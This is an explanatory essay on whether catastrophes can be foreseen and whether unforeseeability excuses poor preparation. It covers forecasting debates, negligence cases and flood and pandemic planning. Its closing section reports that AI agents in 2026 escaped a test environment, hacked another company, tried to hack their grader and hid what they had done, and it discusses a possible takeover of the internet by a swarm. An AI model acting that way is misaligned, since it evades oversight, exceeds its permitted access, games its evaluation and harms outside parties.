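| Written and dated beforehand? | Yes | He warned publicly in March, but an international commission found no evidence that he gave officials a valid warning of this earthquake |
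| How closely did it match? | Right area and roughly the right strength of shaking, with no date | A large earthquake within days, but near Sulmona, some 50 km away |
| Probability and deadline? | Shaking with a 10 per cent chance of being exceeded in 50 years | A deadline but no probability |
| Equally confident warnings that came to nothing? | Much of the Apennines had a similar rating, and most of it stayed quiet | At least two false alarms |
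| Who had access? | Everyone, including builders | The public and local officials |

The earthquake was therefore foreseeable enough to guide decisions about how strongly to build in L'Aquila, but not about whether to sleep outdoors on the night of 5 April. The tremors had raised the risk, but most swarms of tremors end without a large earthquake.

Bernstein et al. (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, see hindsight bias in the court's judgement that the six scientists and the official should have known more than they did. But prosecutors also argued that the group had assessed the danger carelessly and that the official had falsely reassured residents. People can be at fault for what they say about an uncertain danger even if they couldn't have predicted the event. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the scientists and reduced the official's sentence.

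### How little one event proves

Suppose Ann puts the chance of a certain disaster at 1 per cent a year and Ben puts it at 5 per cent. If the disaster happens this year, it favours Ben's estimate by 5 to 1, because he gave it five times the probability. That evidence is modest, and someone who already had good reason to think Ann's estimate ten times as likely to be right as Ben's should still think it twice as likely.

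Quiet years are even weaker evidence. Ann gave each quiet year a probability of 0.99 and Ben gave it 0.95, so ten in a row favour Ann by (0.99/0.95)¹⁰, or about 1.5 to 1. It would take 39 quiet years to offset the evidence from one disaster. People usually start arguing publicly about who was right within days of the disaster, when Ben looks like much the better forecaster.

Researchers can learn faster by scoring forecasts of many different events, but the usual scores work poorly when the events are rare. The simplest score is the share of correct answers, but *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) shows that it stops reflecting the ability to detect events as they become very rare. A forecaster who always answers "no" about events with a 1 in 1,000 chance will be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

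Tournaments often use the Brier score instead, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance is 1 per cent, Ann will beat Ben by an average of only 0.0016 per question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) compares skill at forecasting such rare events with skill on questions that look like coin tosses, where some insight can improve the score from 0.25 to 0.15. A tournament that mixes the two kinds of question will rank people almost entirely by their scores on the second kind.

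A third measure is calibration, which compares the probabilities people gave with how often the events happened. A cautious forecaster can score better on it than an insightful one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a forecaster who assigns each of 100 cardinals a 1 per cent chance of becoming pope. This forecaster is certain to be perfectly calibrated, because exactly one cardinal will be elected. Another forecaster gives 10 per cent to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5 per cent to each of the others. The second forecast is much more useful but less well calibrated.

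### Taleb against the superforecasters

Taleb (2019) argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that one could learn little about exposure to catastrophe from even a perfect record on yes-or-no questions, because such questions leave out how large the event is. He gives the example of a trader who says that the market will probably rise but bets on a fall. This is consistent if the market has a 70 per cent chance of gaining 1 per cent and a 30 per cent chance of losing 10 per cent, because the average result is a loss of 2.3 per cent.

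To make the argument precise, Taleb and colleagues choose a threshold K. They compare the probability P that a loss X exceeds it with G, the expected loss from events above the threshold:

G = K·P + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

If every such event stopped exactly at the threshold, G would equal K·P. The integral adds the losses beyond the threshold. With thin tails, it becomes negligible relative to K·P as the threshold rises. Under a power law with exponent α above 1, G is α/(α − 1) times K·P, or 3 times K·P if α is 1.5 and 11 times if α is 1.1. If α is 1 or less, as Cirillo and Taleb found for pandemics, G is infinite unless something caps the losses.

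P and G can also move in opposite directions. If large wars became half as frequent but three times as deadly, a forecaster could correctly predict fewer wars even as expected deaths rose by half. For this reason, Taleb and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on single-number forecasts, called the use of forecasting tournaments to assess extreme risks the "superforecasting" masquerade.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research created superforecasting, replied with Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers that it had never aimed to assess extreme risks. American intelligence agencies had sponsored the tournaments to improve their analysts' judgement. The organisers needed questions that could be settled soon, and chose events that experts considered between 10 and 90 per cent likely. On more than 400 such questions over four years, Tetlock's team had Brier scores (a measure of forecasting error) 25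 to 70 per cent lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of analysts with access to secret information.

Tetlock and colleagues argue that the two programmes complement each other. Better forecasters predict more events with the same number of false alarms, and policymakers then decide how many false alarms to accept. Taleb's concern for extreme risks is a reason to accept many. But he grants that some claims of risk are frivolous, and Tetlock and colleagues ask how he could reject those without judging how probable they are. Without such judgements, anyone with a frightening enough story could stop any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider.

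They also concede that their methods probably help less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how rare an event must be before the methods stop helping.

Taleb and colleagues were not persuaded. They wrote in 2023 that skill at predicting P gives no information about G, and asked what practical difference it would make to refine the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 per cent. Tetlock and colleagues had already offered a better example, asking what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1 to 10 per cent.

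Taleb is right that P alone doesn't determine G, but his stronger claim that P gives no information about G is hard to reconcile with his own statistics. He and his co-authors say that the shape of a fat tail is stable and can be estimated. If the shape stays the same, G is proportional to P, so a tenfold rise in the chance of a pandemic means a tenfold rise in expected deaths. Forecasts of P would mislead only if the shape changed too. Tetlock and colleagues themselves raise the more serious doubt about whether anyone can estimate P well for very rare events.

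### The exchange with Ioannidis

The Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis also thought forecasting had failed during COVID-19, but for different reasons. In March 2020 he had warned that governments were making huge decisions without reliable data. That June the forecasting researchers Pierre Pinson and Spyros Makridakis arranged for him and Taleb to publish their views at the same time, as Pinson explains in *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020).

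Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) listed Covid-19 forecasts that had turned out far too high. New York's governor had said the state might need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April it had 18,569 Covid-19 patients in hospital. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month of the state's reopening, and 896 people died. They also cited a 2009 forecast of between 3,100 and 65,000 deaths from swine flu in Britain, where 457 people died. Their other historical example is a forecast of up to 150,000 deaths from foot-and-mouth disease, but the paper they cite for it is about BSE in sheep.

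Some of the predicted deaths and hospital admissions may have been avoided because people took the forecasts seriously. Taleb and colleagues argue that nobody can judge a forecast by its accuracy once people have acted on it. Their argument is fair for New York, where most people were staying at home by April, but it would also protect any forecast from criticism. A forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting what will happen if people act and what will happen if they don't.

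Taleb objected mainly to forecasting a single number. Taleb (2020) wrote that forecasters "would have been wrong even if they got the prediction right". His example is a distribution in which 85 per cent of results fall below the average, and half fall below 13 per cent of it. A forecast of the average would usually be too high, but a planner who relied on the typical result would miss the few cases that matter most.

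Taleb and Ioannidis also drew opposite lessons from uncertainty. Taleb thought poor data made the decision easier, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off the plane. Ioannidis and colleagues accepted "better-safe-than-sorry" measures at first, but wanted governments to drop extreme forecasts once better evidence arrived, because the measures also did harm. They acknowledged that millions might still die in a later wave, as later happened.

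Ioannidis and colleagues also objected that Cirillo and Taleb's 72 epidemics were the most famous in history, and that thousands of others might have killed more than 1,000 people without anyone recording them. Taleb and colleagues answered that they were deliberately studying extremes, and that random samples of 30 of the 72 epidemics gave similar exponents. But resampling a list can't reveal epidemics that are missing from it. The missing ones are probably small, so leaving them out affects the estimated shape of the far tail less than the estimated chance that a new outbreak will become a catastrophe, and officials in January 2020 needed both estimates.

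The statistician Andrew Gelman sided partly with Taleb in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), writing that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard". Later evaluations also found forecasting difficult. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* found that the best of 22 models were quite accurate, but that most modellers had understated their uncertainty. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* examined 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made up to four weeks ahead. The forecast ranges were supposed to contain the true figure 95 per cent of the time, but they did so less than half the time while cases were climbing in the three largest waves, when hospitals most needed reliable forecasts.

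### Forecasters' record on rare disasters

Forecasters have a good record on ordinary questions. An October 2026 study of about a million settled questions found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas (EconoTimes, *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, 2026). AI systems now do about as well as people in some contests. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a statistical tie between the ten best bots and ten professional forecasters.

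The closest thing to a test on catastrophic risks is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists. They forecast the chance of human extinction by 2100 and nearer events connected with weapons, climate and technology. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions whose outcomes were known when the institute reported on them. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither group beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, although the median of all their forecasts may have done slightly better.

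The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. As the example of Ann and Ben shows, such results can hardly distinguish a good forecaster of disasters from someone who always expects a quiet year. People's accuracy on the settled questions also had no clear relation to their estimates of long-term risks, so the tournament is little help in deciding whose estimate of a catastrophe to trust.

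Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledged in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. The institute's next batch of questions will resolve in 2030.

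## Does calling a catastrophe unforeseeable excuse a failure to prepare?

After a disaster, the people whose job was to prepare for it often say that nobody could have foreseen it. This defence against blame has two premises: that nobody could have foreseen the disaster, and that people are not to blame for failing to prepare for something they could not foresee.

People who call a catastrophe unforeseeable rarely say outright that this excuses a failure to prepare. When President Trump signed the first emergency spending bill for the pandemic on 6 March 2020, he called the virus "an unforeseen problem" that "came out of nowhere", according to the White House transcript. At a briefing on 23 March, he said that "something that nobody could have ever thought possible" had hit the economy (White House, 2020). Three days later, Taleb and the fund manager Mark Spitznagel spelled out the conclusion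 in Incerto's online essay *Corporate Socialism* (2020). They wrote that some people call the pandemic a black swan, "hence something unexpected so not planning for it is excusable".

In 2011 a tsunami flooded the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) nuclear plant at Fukushima, and three reactors melted down. According to Fortune (2022), TEPCO executives argued in court that a 2002 government assessment of the danger was unreliable and that they could not have foreseen so large a wave.

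Local officials in Texas said something similar after the Guadalupe River flooded Kerr County in the early hours of 4 July 2025, killing more than 100 people. Rob Kelly, the county's chief elected official, and W.B. Thomas, its emergency coordinator, told state legislators that they had no idea what was coming, as The Texas Tribune (2025) reported.

### Foreseeing floods and foreseeing this flood

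The argument works only if "foresee" means the same thing in both premises. Kelly and Thomas may well have been unaware that the river would rise that night. But installing a siren doesn't require knowing the date of a flood, and the county had known for years that floods were likely.

At a meeting in March 2016, a county commissioner said the area was probably "one of the highest flood-prone regions in the entire state", according to The Texas Tribune. Thomas told the meeting that the existing system only flashed lights at river crossings, and he asked for one that staff could operate from a central point. A flood in 1987 had killed ten teenagers during a camp evacuation. The county's plan rated flash flooding "highly likely", with a "major" impact on public safety, according to a headline from Good Morning America (2025).

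So the officials could not have foreseen this particular flood long in advance, but they had foreseen the kind of event. Thomas was ill at home and didn't know the flood would come that night, which helps to explain why he was asleep until about 5.30 a.m. but not why the county had no sirens. Trump's remark is also ambiguous between the particular event and the kind of event. Nobody in 2018 could have identified the virus, but a government could still have stocked masks.

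### When ignorance is itself a fault

Even someone who did not know about a danger may be to blame for not knowing, which philosophers call culpable ignorance. Aristotle mentions lawmakers who doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the offender could have stayed sober. In an example Holly Smith discussed in 1983, a doctor blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know the treatment is dangerous, but only because he neglected to read the medical journal that reported the danger.

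Philosophers disagree about what makes such ignorance blameworthy. Gideon Rosen argues that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if the ignorance results from something they did knowing it was wrong. If the doctor sincerely believed that he had no need to read the journal, then on Rosen's view he is to blame only if that belief ultimately resulted from such an act. Since this history is hard to establish, Rosen concludes that we can rarely be confident in blaming anyone. George Sher holds instead that people can be responsible for failing to notice what someone in their position should have noticed, even if they never knowingly neglected anything.

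British pandemic planning failed in both ways. When COVID-19 arrived, the government had not completed most of the recommendations from Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 influenza rehearsal. Anyone who delayed that work while knowing it was urgent could be to blame even by Rosen's test. The planners who left a coronavirus pandemic out of the risk register seem to have sincerely believed that influenza was the main danger. We can blame them only if we accept something like Sher's view and also think that a competent planner who knew about SARS and MERS would have included a coronavirus pandemic.

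### What would a reasonable person have foreseen?

Judges in negligence cases use a standard close to Sher's. They ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have known and done, so ignorance alone doesn't protect a defendant from liability.

Courts usually require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 House of Lords case, workers had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The Lords held the workers' employer liable because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion itself was unforeseeable.

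Foreseeability alone doesn't make someone negligent, because almost anything is foreseeable to some degree. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person should take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Courts rarely have numbers for these factors, but they weigh much the same things.

A judge had to weigh them for the pandemic in the Federal Court of Australia's *Karpik v Carnival plc (The Ruby Princess) (Initial Trial)* (2023). The cruise ship Ruby Princess left Sydney on 8 March 2020, two days after Trump said the virus had come out of nowhere, with about 2,671 passengers and 1,146 crew. Henry Karpik, a retired police officer, caught COVID-19 on board and spent nearly two months in hospital. The Otago Daily Times' *Negligence ruling upheld for Ruby Princess Covid cruise* reports that 663 passengers tested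 positive and 28 people died. Karpik's wife, Susan, sued on behalf of the passengers. The defendants were Princess Cruise Lines, which owned and operated the ship, and Carnival, which had chartered it.

Justice Angus Stewart found that the companies "knew or ought to have known" about the heightened risk. In February the virus had spread on two of their other ships, the Diamond Princess and the Grand Princess. The companies knew that people without symptoms could infect others, so screening would miss some carriers. Passengers on the Ruby Princess's previous voyage, which had ended that morning, had suffered an outbreak of respiratory illness.

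The judge then considered the cost of cancelling. The companies gave no evidence on this, but their behaviour suggested the cost was manageable. They offered free cancellation on cruises leaving from the next day on, and five days later they suspended all cruises worldwide. They had also apparently been willing to cancel this one if any of nine tests from the previous voyage had come back positive. He concluded that a reasonable person in their position would have cancelled.

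In July 2025, three appeal judges upheld the finding of negligence in the Federal Court of Australia's *Karpik v Carnival plc (The Ruby Princess)* (2025), although the companies had argued that they followed the guidelines of the leading health bodies. Following official guidance is a weaker excuse for a company that has already seen outbreaks on its own ships.

The ruling was only about what the companies knew on one day in March 2020, when the virus was already spreading. The court did not have to decide whether a cruise line should have prepared for a pandemic in 2019, which is the harder question about foreseeability. It awarded Mrs Karpik just A$4,423.48 for medical costs, plus interest, because her own illness was mild and she had already received a refund.

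### One warning, two verdicts

TEPCO's shareholders relied on a much older warning, a 2002 government assessment. It implied a tsunami of up to 15.6 metres, and the 2011 wave was up to 15 metres, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen ($97 billion). In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the order and held that the tsunami had not been foreseeable.

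The courts disagreed about how reliable a warning has to be before directors must act on it. The law professor Hamabe explains in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* that the District Court found the assessment scientifically credible and held that the executives owed a higher duty of care because an accident would be catastrophic. The High Court stressed the uncertainty of the seismology and noted that other government agencies had not used the assessment in their planning. Hamabe sides with the District Court. He would have excused the executives if nobody had told them about the risk, but they knew of the assessment and looked for other experts whose opinions justified delay.

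Hand's formula supports the District Court's ruling, at least for cheap precautions. Suppose the executives had doubted the assessment so much that they put the chance of such a wave at only 1 in 1,000 a year. With a potential loss of 13.3 trillion yen, the expected loss would still have been 13.3 billion yen a year, or more than $90 million. That would justify spending a good deal on watertight doors and on backup generators higher up the hill. It might not justify closing the plant, the precaution that judges considered in the separate criminal trial before acquitting three executives in 2019. A court that asks only whether a disaster was foreseeable, without specifying the precaution, will tend to demand too much evidence for cheap ones.

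According to Hamabe, the High Court also said that the present directors might be held responsible for a similar accident in future. Later directors would then be unable to excuse a failure to prepare as the directors in 2011 could, because they would already know that such a tsunami can happen.

### Preparing without a forecast

The other premise, that nobody is to blame for failing to prepare for what they could not foresee, assumes that preparation depends on prediction. The organisers of the Wimbledon tennis championships did not predict a pandemic, but after SARS in 2003 they bought insurance that covered cancellation because of one. According to press reports in 2020, they had paid about £1.5 million a year for 17 years, or roughly £25 million in all, and were expected to receive about £114 million for that year's cancelled tournament. They were able to share £10 million among the players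 who would have competed.

At those prices, the insurance would break even if the chance of a claim were about 1.3 per cent a year, which is close to how often pandemics on the scale of COVID-19 seem to occur. To justify buying it, the club therefore needed to assume only that pandemics would continue at roughly their past rate.

Few other organisers had such cover. The French Open reportedly had none, and its organisers moved it from May to September and held it before small crowds. In 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re helped launch a policy that covered hotels, airlines and other businesses against losses from epidemics, but hardly anyone bought it. The businesses that didn't buy it can't say that nobody had thought of a pandemic, though some may have reasonably judged that the price was too high.

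Insurance can't solve the problem for everyone, because in a pandemic nearly all policyholders claim at once. Insurers withdrew most pandemic cover in 2020, and Wimbledon had none for 2021.

Taleb and Spitznagel recommend buffers, meaning spare cash and low debt. They compare a buffer to a second kidney, which people carry without knowing what might damage the first. They oppose bailing out companies that spent their cash buying back their own shares, because this punishes competitors that were cautious. A company can hold spare cash without foreseeing a virus, so failing to foresee one doesn't excuse having no cash.

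### The ruin argument

A cancelled tournament can take place the following year, but some losses are permanent. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, call such a loss ruin. A gambler who loses everything can't bet again, and an extinct species can't return. They argue that if people suspect an action of risking ruin for society as a whole, its proposers must show with near-certainty that it is safe, and its opponents don't have to prove that it is dangerous.

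Their first argument is that a small risk of ruin becomes large if it is repeated enough times. If the chance of ruin is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per exposure, the chance of survival falls to about 37 per cent after 10,000 exposures. Each exposure may seem reasonable on its own, but anyone who accepts one for that reason has the same reason to accept the next.

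The calculation assumes that people keep running the same risk. If the chance is instead 1 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance of ever being ruined is just under 2 per cent. Taleb and colleagues say that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". That advice makes sense for a danger that continues unchanged, but it is too strong for one that people face once or are steadily reducing.

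They also argue that ruin can't be included in a cost-benefit analysis. They treat the harm as infinite because it lasts forever. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

A third argument is that uncertainty, the usual excuse for failing to prepare, is a reason for more caution. If the effects of a policy follow a bell curve and ruin lies 3 standard deviations below the average, the chance of ruin is about 0.13 per cent. If the policymakers' model is so poor that the true spread is twice as wide, ruin is only 1.5 standard deviations below the average, and its chance is about 6.7 per cent, some 50 times higher. Taleb and colleagues conclude from this argument that people who distrust climate models should want stricter climate policies.

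### Can precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing. Nearly every action carries some risk, as does doing nothing, so anyone who followed the principle consistently could not choose any course.

Taleb and colleagues reply that they would apply the principle only where harm can spread through a whole system and the distribution of harm has a fat tail. They exclude crossing a road, because one pedestrian's death doesn't cause others, and vaccination, because they don't consider its risks systemic. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear power, because an accident does local damage. But they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed in the wild.

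These limits address the complaint about crossing the road, but not Sunstein's deeper point that precautions can be dangerous too. Taleb and colleagues partly accept this point. They warn that measures against one threat may create new systemic risks, and they prefer removing the source of a danger to adding another intervention. But people can't remove the source of some dangers. The only defence against an approaching asteroid, for example, would be a new and risky technology.

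Precaution also harms people. Scientists developed golden rice, a genetically modified crop, to supply vitamin A to poor people who lack it. The deficiency can blind or kill children. Taleb and colleagues answer that vitamins can reach those people in other ways and that bad policy causes most hunger. They compare modifying crops to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. The comparison assumes that these crops carry a real chance of ruin, which is the point in dispute.

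The principle also needs a threshold for which suspicions count. Taleb and colleagues say that some risks have "practically" zero probability, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. That is sensible, but it conflicts with their argument that when harm is infinite, even the tiniest probability of it outweighs every benefit. Once they ignore some very small probabilities, they have to judge how small is small enough. Tetlock and colleagues raised the same problem when they asked Taleb how he would reject frivolous warnings.

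A weaker version of the principle avoids most of these difficulties. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, says that where serious or irreversible environmental damage is threatened, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It doesn't require anyone to prove safety, and it takes costs into account. It is also enough to reject the excuse in most real cases. Sirens in Kerr County and masks in Britain would have been defensible without appealing to infinite harm, and neither disaster was ruin as Taleb and colleagues define it.

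### The resilience principle

Barth and Schreft accept that some financial crises are unforeseeable and ask what governments can still do about them. They compare the point at which a shock would stop the financial system from functioning to the edge of a cliff. Nobody knows exactly where the edge is, so they say policy should keep the system well back from it.

They argue that markets will not provide enough resilience. Traders can't put a price on an event that nobody has thought of. Each firm also bears the whole cost of its own caution, while the benefit of a stable system goes to everyone. The government has to fill the gap, and Barth and Schreft do not think this requires it to predict crises any better than banks do. They recommend policies with three properties:

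- Adaptable policies adjust to changing conditions, as far as possible automatically.
- Universal policies apply to nearly all firms and markets, so that risky business can't simply move to wherever the rules don't apply.
- Systemic policies protect the essential functions of the whole system without trying to save every firm in it.

Stock market circuit breakers are a policy that adapts automatically. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent, unless the market is about to close. At 20 per cent they stop trading for the day. The trigger is the size of the fall, so the rule works whether the cause is a war, a virus or a software fault. It halted trading four times in March 2020, although nobody had written it with a pandemic in mind.

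Barth and Schreft also propose a buffer for every business with limited liability. A company would pay 1 per cent of its profits into the buffer in the first year, 2 per cent in the next profitable year, and so on until the rate reached a maximum. It could draw on the money only in an emergency, and would have to use it up before receiving any government help. A company with steady profits would have saved 15 per cent of a year's profits after five years and 55 per cent after ten, if the maximum rate were at least 10 per cent. These savings would help it through a short closure, but probably not through most of a year without customers.

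One objection is that a government's promise to rescue the system encourages people to take risks. Barth and Schreft find this far-fetched, because a firm that wanted to exploit a bailout would have to choose the risk that brings everyone down together. They think firms usually take on too much risk because their competitors are doing it. Taleb and Spitznagel disagree, saying that bailouts encourage companies never to insure themselves. The possibility of rescue can lead a company to save less even if it doesn't plan on being rescued. Barth and Schreft partly concede this point by saying that their buffer would offset risk-taking caused by government support.

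Resilience also costs money in years without a crisis. Barth and Schreft write that people's ability to argue about resilience policies after a crisis proves that the policies succeeded, but the system might have survived with cheaper policies or with none.

### What the excuse gets right

People who judge a decision after a disaster are often unfair to those who made it. The hindsight experiments described earlier measured estimates of probability, but in 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested blame directly, using the case of a city deciding whether to pay for a precaution against a flood. Some participants made the decision in advance. Others learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and judged whether it had been negligent. Both groups had the same information about the risk and the same rule, which was to require the precaution if a flood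 was more than 10 per cent likely. About a quarter of those deciding in advance wanted the precaution, but more than half of those who knew about the flood found the city negligent. Telling people to guard against hindsight made no real difference.

In an experiment that David Lagnado and Shelley Channon published in 2008, people blamed an action more when its bad outcome had been highly foreseeable. Hindsight makes an outcome look more foreseeable, and therefore also makes the person responsible look more blameworthy.

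A fairer test is whether the decision would still seem negligent if no disaster had followed. If Kerr County was wrong to go without sirens, every county with the same risk and budget was equally wrong, including those where the river stayed low. Anyone unwilling to blame those other counties is probably reacting to the deaths in Kerr County rather than to its decision.

The excuse is also partly valid because no government can act on every warning. Kerr County wanted a flood warning system costing about $1 million, which The Texas Tribune reports was hard to fund in a small county where voters disliked taxes. In 2017 the county applied for a federal grant of $731,413, but the state rejected the application because the county lacked an up-to-date hazard plan. When the county applied again, places damaged by Hurricane Harvey had priority.

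Even so, the system looks cheap by Hand's formula. The US transport department values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it assesses safety measures. At that value, a $1 million system would be worth buying if it had an 8 per cent chance of saving one life before it wore out. Running costs would raise the required chance, but the system would still be worth buying for a river with Kerr County's history.

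County officials told a hearing that none of the alert systems in place could have prevented the disaster, according to FOX 4's *Families of flood victims call for new alert systems*. But that claim covers only the systems the county had, and the complaint is that it had no sirens. The town of Comfort, further down the river, sounded its sirens that morning and nobody there died, although the water took longer to arrive. Warnings do not always work, however. Raymond Howard, a council member in nearby Ingram, ignored the first two alerts on his phone before he went out to wake his neighbours.

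### "Everyone knew" as an excuse

The label "grey rhino" can also serve as an excuse. If a danger was obvious to everybody, each person can say somebody else should have dealt with it. The day after the flood, Kelly explained the lack of sirens by saying that "the public reeled at the cost". Later that month, he told legislators that he had no idea what was coming. The two statements are consistent, since the first is about floods in general and the second is about this flood, but both shift blame away from the county's leaders.

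Many people could share the blame. The state had rejected the grant application, federal money had gone elsewhere, and residents had demanded lower taxes. The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to find anyone responsible for the whole of it. But each person's responsibility doesn't have to shrink as more people join in. If two lifeguards both ignore a drowning swimmer, each is as much to blame as if he had been alone.

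It is more useful to ask who had the information, the authority and the money at the same time. In Kerr County the commissioners had all three by 2021, when the county received $10.2 million in federal pandemic aid that it could have spent on flood protection. They had discussed flood warnings nearly two dozen times since 2016. They spent $7 million of the aid on a radio system for emergency services, about $1 million on stipends and raises for sheriff's employees, and some of the rest on a walking path. In a survey with 180 responses, 42 per cent had wanted the county to refuse the money. The record supports criticising the commissioners for their priorities more than for indifference, since the radio system was not a frivolous purchase and it is unclear whether they realised that the rules allowed them to buy a warning system.

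### Does blame make people prepare?

Excusing a failure may make the next one more likely. McGillivray warned in The Conversation that people who treat an event as astronomically rare will not prepare for the next one, and that the label becomes "a crutch by those who failed to prepare". *Covid-19 pandemic is not a black swan event* (Kaul, 2021) quotes the economist Ryan Bourne's view that it suits both politicians and chief executives to believe nobody could have foreseen the pandemic. Politicians then don't have to explain why they were unprepared, and Kaul adds that companies find it easier to ask for public money.

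Bourne also says that voters reward politicians who hand out relief after a crisis and ignore those who prepared for one. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found good evidence for this in the United States when they compared disaster spending with the results of presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for spending on preparedness, even though each dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. A politician who neglects preparation is therefore responding to what voters want, so voters share some of the blame.

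South Korea's experience suggests that blame can change these incentives. Kaul attributes the country's good early response to COVID-19 to the public criticism its government had received over MERS in 2015. But officials had also learned from the MERS outbreak itself, so it is hard to say how much the criticism added. In Kerr County, public anger led Texas leaders to say within days that sirens should be in place by the following summer. A year later the county had half a dozen, but the plan for when to sound them was still unfinished, according to Satija and Grunau (2026), in *Kerr County has new flood sirens*.

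Nobody seems to have tested whether the labels themselves make a difference. McGillivray's warning about "black swan" and Wucker's hope that "grey rhino" will push people to act are both plausible, but they rest on anecdotes. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving two groups of officials the same description of a danger, including its probability and the cost of preventing it, but calling it a black swan for one group and a grey rhino for the other. They could then compare how much each group chose to spend on prevention.

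## Has a catastrophic AI crisis been foreseen?

If advanced AI ever causes a catastrophe, investigators will look for earlier warnings and find plenty. Hindsight distorts most such searches because they begin after the disaster. As of December 2026, nobody knows whether such a catastrophe will happen, so this is a good time to record who has warned of what.

The best-known early warnings date from 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. In May hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety. It called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear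 war, but gave no cause, date or probability for such an extinction.

Later warnings were more detailed. In the second *International AI Safety Report* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts listed loss of control over AI among the risks. They judged that existing systems couldn't yet cause it but were getting better at the relevant skills, such as working without supervision. They reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely it was.

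Amodei had published his own warning a few days earlier, in January 2026. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei wrote that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its next generation without human help (quoted by the computing specialist Lockwood).

### The warnings of September 2026

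In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a closed test environment and reached the internet. About 700 of them hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, to complete their test, and tried to hide what they had done, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed other attacks by their models. In every case, the testers had removed safeguards to see what the models could do.

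Amodei called for a worldwide AI slowdown on 12 September, days after an Anthropic employee had resigned over safety, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). One of the two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

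Amodei's other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program grading them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have been catastrophic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

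That puts the danger between March and September 2027. Few warnings about AI are as specific, but Amodei gave no probability and described what a swarm could do, not what it would do, so he would not be proved wrong if no disaster happens in 2027. Evaluators could check his claim by testing what the models of September 2027 can do on a sealed network.

Amodei asked for action in three steps:

- Every leading AI company would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of its employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
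- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Governments would have to help, because the law makes some agreements between competitors difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

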